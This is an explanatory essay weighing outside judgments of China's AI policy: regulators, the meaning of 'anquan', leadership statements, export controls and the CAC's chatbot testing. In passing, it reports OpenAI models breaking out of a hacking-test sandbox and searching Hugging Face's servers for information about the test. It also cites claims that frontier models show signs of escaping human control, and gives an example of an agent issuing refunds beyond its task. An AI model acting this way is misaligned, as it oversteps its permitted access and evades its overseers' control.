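# Is China's AI development prudent or reckless? How outside analysts judge it

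## What is being judged when China's AI path is called prudent or reckless?

China and the United States are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) judges the best Chinese models to be nearly as powerful as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American leaders. The Chinese government wants AI in as many industries as possible, but it also makes companies register most new public models and test them before release. Outsiders draw opposite conclusions from this record. Some think China takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does, while others think it is rushing ahead and doing little safety work to back up its speeches.

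The disagreement began to matter more in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the world should slow AI development until people understand its risks better. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes a reply he often hears, that America cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. This argument depends on the claim that China won't slow down, which Thompson has heard many people in the industry defend after saying that they are not China experts.

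A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. When a company releases a model as "open-weight", it publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Compute is the processing power, mostly from advanced chips, used to train and run AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match capable humans at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass the best of them in nearly every field. Some researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems. A related fear is loss of control, in which people could no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

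### The state bodies and the companies

Several government bodies share responsibility for AI in China. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes their roles. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and has written and enforced most of the binding rules on AI. A cybersecurity standards committee under it, TC260, turns those rules into technical tests and draws up the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document now in its third version. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, leads the AI+ initiative, a programme of the State Council (China's cabinet) to spread AI through industry, science, services and government. Since the shock of ChatGPT, the NDRC has apparently also been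 responsible for coordinating AI policy across ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the testing and standards work under the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large national projects. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, helps test models for cyber vulnerabilities.

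Sheehan warns that some of this is informed speculation. Beijing never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, for instance, and he cannot say how well it works. He is more confident that power lies with the Communist Party rather than the ministries. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

At least one of these bodies, the CAC, both regulates AI and promotes its use, so they can't be sorted into a careful half and a hurried half. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the CAC among the signatories of a plan to push AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) into factories. China also has no close equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025)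 identifies the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's self-described counterpart to such institutes. By Sheehan's account, Chinese experts pressed for an institute after foreign contacts told China that it would need one to be considered for an international network. The bureaucracy settled on an association of existing organisations, and it is unclear whether the association has any power of its own.

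Six developers matter most here. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are internet giants that also build models. Alibaba makes the widely downloaded Qwen series, and Tencent makes the Hy series. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has been expanding its safety testing. DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM) are younger companies that specialise in AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal. Releasing open weights has been the usual Chinese strategy. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the companies gave up revenue in exchange for trust and worldwide adoption.

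### One word for safety and security

Much of the argument over China's intentions depends on how to read the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The two have come to mean different things in English. AI safety is about systems that do grave harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, while security suggests spies, hackers and hostile states, and in China also threats to the Party's rule. Translators have to choose one, and they have made some odd choices. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper has "security issues" in a passage on Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, where almost any English speaker would write "safety".

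Official translators also translate *anquan* inconsistently. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to a Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) said that AI must be *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which the official English translates as "secure and controllable". A later phrase, literally "*anquan*, reliable and controllable", becomes "safe, secure and controllable". In the official English, Xi also asks how to "ensure security" once algorithms take part in decisions. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the version edited by the newsletter Sinocism, translates this as "how is safety to be guaranteed?"

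Three months later, the commerce ministry used the same phrase to justify export controls it proposed on 16 October for 23 AI technologies. The first reason in its explanation, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), is to make AI *anquan kekong*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) translates this as "the safety and controllability" of the technology.

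If an analyst reads "safe", the proposal is evidence of prudence: Beijing is holding back tools that could attack power grids or government networks anywhere, and the ministry's next words, about keeping AI always under human control, can be taken literally. If the analyst reads "secure", Beijing is keeping valuable technology out of foreign hands, as any great power would, and the proposal is almost no evidence of whether China fears AI itself. The draft supports both readings, depending on the item. ChinaTalk's analysts think the licences for frontier models and chip designs mainly protect intellectual property, and the controls on cyber capabilities mainly protect state security. They also put technology for China's minority languages in the state-security group, though it is hard to fit under any English sense of "AI safety".

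Context can settle some cases. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that senior leaders' earlier calls for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI referred to national security and sovereign control. He read a July 2024 Party decision differently. It called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosafety, and it mentioned AI-generated content in a separate section. So the leadership probably had large-scale dangers to the public in mind. This is a good argument about the kind of danger, but it doesn't establish which AI dangers the leaders meant, and Sheehan himself found the follow-up documents mixed.

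Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this sort of reading is too generous. In 2025 he examined the tests that a chatbot must pass before launch, rather than just the high-level documents. The CAC's standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refreshed monthly, and covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies had signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of Carnegie took as a sign that developers in both countries agree on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville responds that ten of the seventeen also contributed to the CAC's standard, so they knew what the word meant in China. CSET's translators similarly say that a draft standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, deals with some cybersecurity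 problems but mostly with content the Party finds objectionable.

Colville's case is strong on the mandatory tests. It is weaker if he means that *anquan* always puts politics first, because the CAC and its subordinate bodies have moved on to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control over the past two years or so, according to Sheehan's 2026 guide. Two people can quote accurately and still disagree about China if one uses only the test bank and the other only the newer guidance.

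### Five tests

"Prudent" and "reckless" also lump together questions that have separate answers. There are at least five:

1. How fast do Chinese developers push the frontier, in compute, model size and stated ambition?
2. How fast does the country put AI to use in factories, offices, hospitals and government?
3. Which harms do the rules cover?
4. How do developers handle dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon? Do they look for them, remove them, or hold the model back?
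5. How does the military use AI? The Chinese armed forces speak of "intelligentization", by which they mean building AI into weapons, command and planning.

The tests can give different answers for the same company, as they do for Alibaba. In a November 2026 Bloomberg report, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson write that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, so outsiders cannot download the full version and alter it. That looks careful on the fourth test. But in September Alibaba had announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above today's usual size, which would not count as restraint on the first test.

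The same happens with the country as a whole. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of that. By this measure, China is moving slowly at the frontier. AI+, meanwhile, is meant to speed up deployment. Which should weigh more depends on the risk one fears. People worried about runaway superintelligence will care most about the first and fourth tests, while those worried about unreliable software in hospitals will look to the second and third.

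### Choice, constraint and political control

A company can train AI slowly without being careful. Chan argues that having little compute and progressing more slowly leads Chinese companies to think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. They work on self-improvement anyway, and they are trying to go faster. Washington constrained them further in November 2026 by tightening its chip restrictions again. According to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, the new rules also cover Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries.

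One way to tell chosen caution from slowness caused by a chip shortage is to ask whether it would continue if chips became plentiful. Since nobody can run that experiment, the next best evidence is restraint that requires a sacrifice and that scarcity did not force. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. No chip shortage required these moves, but both followed the export proposal, so they may show obedience to the state more than worry inside the companies. In that case, the caution being judged is the government's. Z.ai reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model before opening the weights in August, two months before the proposal, so it looks more like a company acting on its own judgement, though earlier official warnings may have played a part.

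Constraints can also make China look more careless than it is. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin (2026) and his co-contributors include the chips needed for safety evaluation in their account of compute scarcity. ChinaTalk finds that independent AI safety work in China also has almost no funding, and attributes this more to the law than to ideology. Charities must work under Party leadership, and foreign non-profits need a registered office or an approved Chinese partner, in a system that the public-security authorities oversee. Indifference to safety would also produce a thin safety field, so analysts cannot identify the cause from that alone.

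Political control differs from both. A rule against chatbots saying the wrong thing about Tiananmen can be strict, expensive and well enforced, but it does nothing about a model that breaks out of its test environment. It is a mistake to count such a rule as AI safety. It is also a mistake to treat every Chinese content rule as censorship, since some of them, as Chan notes, concern child safety and emotional dependence on chatbots. However, the CAC built a system of compulsory registration and pre-release testing to police content, and a state with such a system can add tests for other dangers more quickly than one that has to start from nothing. That gives Beijing the means to be cautious, but it doesn't show whether Beijing wants to be.

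### Who the analysts are

China specialists such as Sheehan, Chan and the ChinaTalk writers work from Chinese-language documents and conversations with people inside the system, so they are the best placed to say what a text means. They also depend on access, and many of them favour dialogue between the two governments (Sheehan says he thinks it can be productive), which may incline them towards signs of common ground. Their views differ. Among Thompson's interviewees, Sheehan thinks Xi sees AI mainly as a way to help many industries, while Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute calls himself an outlier for believing that Chinese companies are more intent on AGI than most people suppose.

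Security think tanks start from the nature of the Chinese state. *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, by Allen, Attrill and Ryan, comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), where Colville now works too. The evidence these analysts use is often easy to check. In 2025, for example, Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two replied only with praise for government policy, and the third mixed some real suggestions with official ones. This is solid evidence of political control, but it has no bearing on whether the developers could contain a dangerous model. A national security institute also has a professional reason to look for threats.

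AI safety researchers collect Chinese expressions of concern about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, records, for example, that the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, and that hope depends on Beijing being open to persuasion. Scientists' statements are evidence that scientists are worried, but they are weaker evidence of what companies do. The field also has money at stake. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give AI safety $250–600 million a year.

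Journalists, like the two at Bloomberg, draw on product launches, officials' remarks and interviews. They are often the first to report an event but less sure of its cause. They also give more coverage to an escape from a test environment than to a year of uneventful testing.

American developers know the technology first-hand, but they also compete with the companies they are judging. The view that China is reckless helps a developer that wants to keep going at full speed, because it makes slowing down look pointless, while the view that China shares American fears helps one that wants common rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has taken the second view and written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville quoted that sentence to dispute it.

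## Do China's leaders put speed or caution first?

Chinese leaders have tightened and loosened control over AI several times since 2017, so whether they put speed or caution first depends partly on the year. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan try to explain these swings in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that Beijing uses technology as a source of economic growth and leaves companies fairly free when it thinks China is behind, then goes back to imposing political control when it feels strong.

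### Four phases since 2017

The "Go-Go Era" lasted from 2017 to early 2020. The State Council published a plan for China to become a global AI leader by 2030, and provinces competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups jumped from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Regulators did little, mainly because leaders thought China had to catch up. Singer and Sheehan concede that the technology was also too new for a regulatory framework to exist.

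In the "Crackdown Era", from early 2020 to late 2022, the Party felt confident enough to discipline China's technology companies. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew 8.4% in 2021. The authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in these years because it feared that personalised feeds and fake videos would weaken the Party's control of information.

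ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence. China's economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, the United States had just restricted chip exports, and people were protesting against the pandemic lockdowns. The CAC made concessions in the "Catch-Up Era" that followed. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which is effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the final version in July. The economic planners at the NDRC signed it second, after the CAC. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, used "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles, as the title of her analysis.

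The "Crossroads Era" began with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. Confidence returned, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. Singer and Sheehan did not predict what Beijing would do, but they saw early signs of tightening, such as reports that Zhejiang's provincial authorities were screening DeepSeek's investors and that some of the company's staff had handed in their passports.

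### Does the pattern hold in 2026?

Singer and Sheehan write that in 2025, technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. But their own figures show that the two moved together less neatly in the earlier phases than this suggests.

Policy was loose in the Go-Go Era even though the economy was growing at about 6.5% a year. That suggests leaders' confidence in the technology matters more than the state of the economy. If so, one would expect Beijing to have tightened control in 2026.

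*Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, placed China in the "first tier" of global AI development. Yang Jianlei was less confident, complaining in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*, that China still depended on others for advanced training chips and that the main theoretical breakthroughs had come from the West.

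Officials also moved towards more control. In July, regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The commerce ministry proposed its export controls in October. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. China had put off a national AI law during the Catch-Up Era, so this also fits the cycle.

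A simpler explanation, however, is that Beijing may have tightened because it was alarmed when American companies built models in 2026 that were very good at hacking. Singer and Sheehan's account relies on confidence and growth, not the danger of the technology itself. The reports about DeepSeek's investors and passports support their account, because the reports predate those models, while the October proposal's controls on cyber capabilities support the simpler explanation. Both could be true, and four phases are too few to distinguish between them with much confidence.

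### The push to spread AI

None of this tightening stopped the campaign to get AI into use. When Singer and Sheehan wrote, AI+ was still "a policy meme", a rallying cry that conveyed what the leadership wanted without assigning ministries specific tasks. The State Council set numerical targets in August 2025. Its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* calls for the penetration rate (普及率) of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals here are devices with AI built in, such as phones and computers.

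So the target is not that 90% of companies, or 90% of the economy, will run on AI. The sentence also doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of, which could be people, households, firms or devices. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen Shangwen and Gu Yekai, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that generative AI has more than 600 million users, roughly 43% of the population, and that just over 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI. Officials could claim to be near the target or far from it, depending on which figure they chose.

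A vague target can still change behaviour, because local officials want to show they are carrying out the leadership's wishes. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, responded to AI+ by promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Singer and Sheehan describe state-owned companies and local governments hurrying to adopt DeepSeek's models despite billions of dollars of debt, much as they had rushed to buy AI after the 2017 plan. Open-weight models make this easier, because adapting one costs a province far less than training its own.

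Xi himself has objected to some of this. At a conference on cities in July 2025, he complained that officials always proposed the same few projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing in these directions. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports the remark, in an extract quoted by a commenter on a discussion site. Xi was objecting to wasteful copying, so the remark is little evidence of whether he thinks AI is dangerous.

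China has adopted AI quickly in some places where mistakes could hurt someone. Singer and Sheehan mention doctors who used DeepSeek to help draw up treatment plans and officials who used it in searches for missing people. Chen and Gu praise an iFLYTEK medical assistant that helps write patient records in two cities, and factories where AI takes a direct part in production decisions. Calling these uses reckless would also require knowing whether the hospitals tested the models first, whether a doctor checked the output, and whether patients came to harm. Neither account includes this information, so it is fair to worry about these cases but not to count them as accidents.

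The government also warns about the risks of the AI it promotes. The AI+ document calls for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. On 21 April 2026 the State Council encouraged the use of AI programming tools in the services sector, which Trivium China, a policy research firm, read as a nudge to state-owned companies to adopt AI agents. On the same day the Ministry of State Security warned the public about "data poisoning", or corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or consults. The two announcements don't necessarily conflict, but they show why official statements can be found to support either speed or caution.

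### A quiet Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides Chinese policy from 2026 to 2030, looks like evidence that China's leaders are not rushing AI development. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, the columnist Chen Changhua (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", at a time when Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 highest-rated language models. One might have expected AI to dominate the plan because, as DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* points out, it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since Washington and its partners restricted advanced chips.

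An AI-generated summary that the magazine Caixin attaches to Yang's commentary attributes this quietness to fear of job losses, since 42% of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could find their first jobs automated. It adds that state money favours industrial automation over cutting-edge AI research. The funding explanation seems to fit the plan better. A government that feared automation above all would slow down adoption, but the passage Yang quotes from the plan promises to "deepen and expand" AI+ and achieve a revolutionary leap in productivity.

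The plan is more naturally read as an ambitious push to use existing models, with little about building the most powerful model possible. Sheehan told Thompson that AI+ is China's biggest AI policy of recent years, and that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most. But they haven't organised their thinking around AGI the way many Americans have. Low interest in AGI would reduce the danger from a race to superintelligence, at least for now. It isn't the same as caution, though, because leaders who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to prepare for it.

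### How much weight does a Chinese text carry?

The evidence for caution consists largely of speeches and articles, so it matters who wrote them and where they appeared.

A speech by Xi carries the most authority. Lower officials repeat his wording and have to show that their own work follows from it. But the wording is usually general, so a ministry can satisfy it in many ways. It could respond to "AI must remain under human control" by requiring strict tests for dangerous capabilities or by setting up another committee.

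*Qiushi* is the journal of the Party's Central Committee, but its articles don't all carry equal authority. *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition*, by the newsletter writer Manoj, describes a 2026 issue whose lead article was an extract from a speech Xi gave to the Politburo. Scholars wrote some of the other pieces, including one that was quite critical of the state of basic research. A scholar's article in *Qiushi* shows that the Party is willing to print the idea in its own journal, but not that Xi agrees with it. Unsigned or pseudonymous commentaries on the journal's website probably deserve even less weight, except where they quote Xi.

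Ministry documents have less prestige but can be better evidence of what will happen, because companies have to run any test that a regulation requires. A minister's signed essay instead shows how the ministry sees the world, and ministries tend to notice the dangers they are responsible for handling, as when an intelligence service sees a risk of espionage in a new technology.

Academics speak for themselves, even when an official outlet publishes them. In January 2026 the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a scientist who signed the call to pause giant AI experiments. Its publication shows that the subject was allowed, but not that the leadership shared his fears. Still, academics' views can be an early sign of where policy is heading. Singer and Sheehan note that senior scholars close to the government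 began to talk about catastrophic risks, including loss of control, while official policy was still mostly about content. In September 2024, guidance written under the CAC included a loss-of-control scenario.

The strongest evidence would be an idea that appears in a leader's speech and then in a rule that imposes specific duties. A single striking sentence is much weaker evidence, wherever it appears.

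### Xi on human control

Xi has warned about AI in general terms for some time, telling the Politburo in April 2025 that it could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. He was more specific in his speech to the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. In the translation that ChinaTalk quotes, he asked for attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", meaning those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control".

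ChinaTalk concludes that Xi has put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. That may be too strong, because in the same speech he compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that runs a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, explains this as a balance, since stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is a gamble. It defines running fast as home-grown technology, industrial strength and more applications. Its examples of dangers are biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data, and nothing in the explanation concerns an AI system that people can't stop.

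A week later, another writer on the same website, Zhong Yan, took that possibility seriously. Zhong was responding to an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During a test of their hacking skills, the models broke out of their isolated environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), which asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, Zhong says that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because making them is its only goal, and draws the sensible lesson that many harmless-looking steps can add up to something the designers never imagined.

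The commentary also has a political use, because it presents China as the country with the right balance. Zhong faults the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation, and the United States for caring too little about safety, citing the Hugging Face attack as proof. Zhong asks leading companies to develop AI prudently and fit their models with guardrails, but says the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI.

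Even so, the attack may have changed some minds. Sheehan told Thompson that American AI researchers tend to fit each new incident into a story about AGI they already believe, while China's political leaders look at the evidence without assuming that story. If he is right, China's leaders would take more notice of a real escape than of another philosophical argument.

### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

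The most alarming official text so far is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November 2026 in that year's twenty-second issue of *Qiushi*. The byline is Qing Yuan (青原), with no post or institution given.

One sentence attracted nearly all the attention. In it, the author says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象), and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect (与人类预期不一致的目标). The author adds that there could even be major *anquan* risks that threaten human survival (威胁人类生存的重大安全风险). Here *anquan* can hardly mean censorship or the Party's grip on power.

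The phrase 智能爆发 is less precise than its English translation suggests. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean a period of rapid progress rather than AI improving itself in a loop. But earlier passages in Qing's article say that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, with limits that existing assessment methods can hardly predict. That makes the self-improvement reading more likely.

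jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives the deflationary reading, on which the article expresses the journal's own view and no change of policy. These are compatible. Sheehan's claim is about the venue, and the venue is what was new. An expert commentary on the CAC's website had already described loss of control as a possible threat to human survival, according to The Straits Times. With no known office behind Qing Yuan's name, it would be a mistake to treat the sentence as an instruction to anyone. A better sign of a change in policy would be Xi using the phrase, or a regulator citing it to justify a new requirement.

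The sentence ends a paragraph about dangers that cross borders, which also lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing concludes that no country can cope with these dangers alone, which supports the article's case for the United Nations and for the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has set up in Shanghai. The article also criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and it came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. It may therefore have been partly a diplomatic message, though that doesn't mean the warning was insincere.

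Qing wants regulators to move faster to keep up with AI, with better tools for finding vulnerabilities, spotting deepfakes and assessing risks, but doesn't call for slowing development. Qing says governments should draw red lines and keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment. International cooperation should begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, because Qing thinks rivalry between states has made broad agreement impossible for now. That starting point seems poorly matched to the danger if human survival is at stake.

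### The security minister's six risks

Two months before the *Qiushi* article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published a much longer list of dangers. His essay came out on 13 September in a magazine run by the CAC. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* and *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site JRJ, reproduce his six risks in order:

1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" could use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, threatening the political system and its ideology.
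2. **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it cheaper and easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign intelligence services can collect more with AI, and some Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign products.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries, by which he clearly means the United States, use "national security" as a reason to withhold chips and other technology.
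5. **Social governance.** Opaque or biased algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions create problems that the law is too slow to handle.
6. **War.** AI is changing how armies find targets and make decisions, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The six don't include the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Catherine Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that the essay doesn't mention human extinction, and concludes that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), calls the essay one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses AI's dangers. It finds that Chen sees them mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.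 The essay appeared a day after Amodei called for slowing AI development, but Chen didn't mention that call, and the reporters saw no sign of coordination.

To address the dangers he lists, Chen wants stronger Party leadership, better coordination between agencies, a platform for supervising AI, early warnings and regular guidance for companies and government departments. He also wants more data, more computing infrastructure and more research into chips, software and the basic principles of AI. If dependence on American technology is one of the main dangers, building Chinese technology faster counts as a safety measure, though an American worried about superintelligence would conclude nearly the opposite.

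But it is unclear how far Chen speaks for the leadership. His order of risks closely follows his ministry's job, and a science minister might have ranked them differently. He was also making similar points before these models existed. In September 2025 he wrote in the same magazine that foreign attempts to suppress China's cyber industry were the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). In an earlier article, he named online rumours as the most prevalent hazard and weak infrastructure as the biggest hidden one (Liu, *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure, state security chief warns*). In April 2026, according to Trivium China, he listed six threats to China in general in *Qiushi*, including subversion, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. AI seems to have given him new examples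 of dangers that he already worried about.

### Control against speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026) that the Chinese debate is about how fast AI can spread without weakening the state's control. The American debate, by contrast, is between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who want to build faster. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, similarly concludes that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

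Much of the evidence supports them. Chen puts political security first. Singer and Sheehan describe swings between control and growth, and in the Crackdown Era the CAC worried about what people read, not about whether a model would escape. Even the softening of 2023 fits, because regulators gave up some control to speed up development.

This reading fits the summer and autumn of 2026 less well. Zhong Yan was writing about an AI system that escaped its developers' control, and Qing Yuan about a threat to everyone's survival. These can also be called fears of losing control, but "control" then has two meanings. The Party wants to control how people use AI, and it also wants AI systems to stay under human control. These aims overlap when a hacking model threatens a power grid, since an attack would endanger both the public and the state. But a politically obedient model can still be technically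 dangerous, in which case it meets the first aim and not the second.

Lee's argument is most useful for predicting which risks would make Beijing act against its economic interests. It implies that officials would act quickly against a model that spread political rumours or helped foreign hackers, but would be slower to restrain a useful, well-behaved Chinese model just because researchers thought its successor might be hard to control. Those researchers can cite Xi's insistence on human control, but so far neither he nor *Qiushi* has said that China should accept slower development to ensure that control.

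## What do China's AI rules require, and which dangers do they reach?

Xi's demand that AI stay under human control affects a company only once a regulator turns it into a duty. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that most of the duties now in force apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. These companies have to satisfy the CAC before and after launch, while a company that only trains a model, or uses one in its own offices, has much less to do.

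### How a chatbot gets to market

The CAC wrote its rules one technology at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees next in a feed, took effect in 2022 and set up a registry where companies describe their algorithms to the regulator. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning generated voices, faces and other media, followed in January 2023, and measures on generative AI that August. According to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. Rules for services that imitate a person, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026.

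The newer rules add to the older ones, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has to go through roughly these steps:

1. It makes sure its training data comes from lawful sources and that its annotators follow clear instructions. Regulators can inspect the data, the annotation and the algorithms.
2. It tests the model with the question bank that the CAC's standard requires. At least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political.
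3. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could, the company submits a security assessment and files its algorithm with the CAC. The rules call this filing rather than licensing, but in practice a company waits for the CAC to accept it.
4. It launches the service with labels on what the model generates. Some are visible to users, and others sit in a file's metadata.
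5. It keeps removing banned content, answering complaints and protecting users for as long as the service runs, and regulators can step in if it doesn't.

According to a Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the generative AI measures, then released several major products once the measures took effect. Beijing has shown it will delay a popular technology when the rules aren't ready. But the delay applied only to releases, and the companies could keep training better models in the meantime.

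Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledges gaps in the testing. He says in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. A regulator would need such tests to detect tampering in a model whose answers all looked acceptable.

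### Agents and the OpenClaw craze

Testing a model's answers is less useful when the product is an agent, which can do damage without writing anything objectionable. A Chinese legal analysis on Mondaq gives the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but has permission to issue refunds, and issues one.

Early in 2026, many Chinese users tried AI agents through OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their own accounts. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes the short-lived frenzy as a sign that even people in China with no technical background are willing to experiment with agents. This is awkward for regulators because users run the software themselves, so there may be no single provider to assess and file with the CAC.

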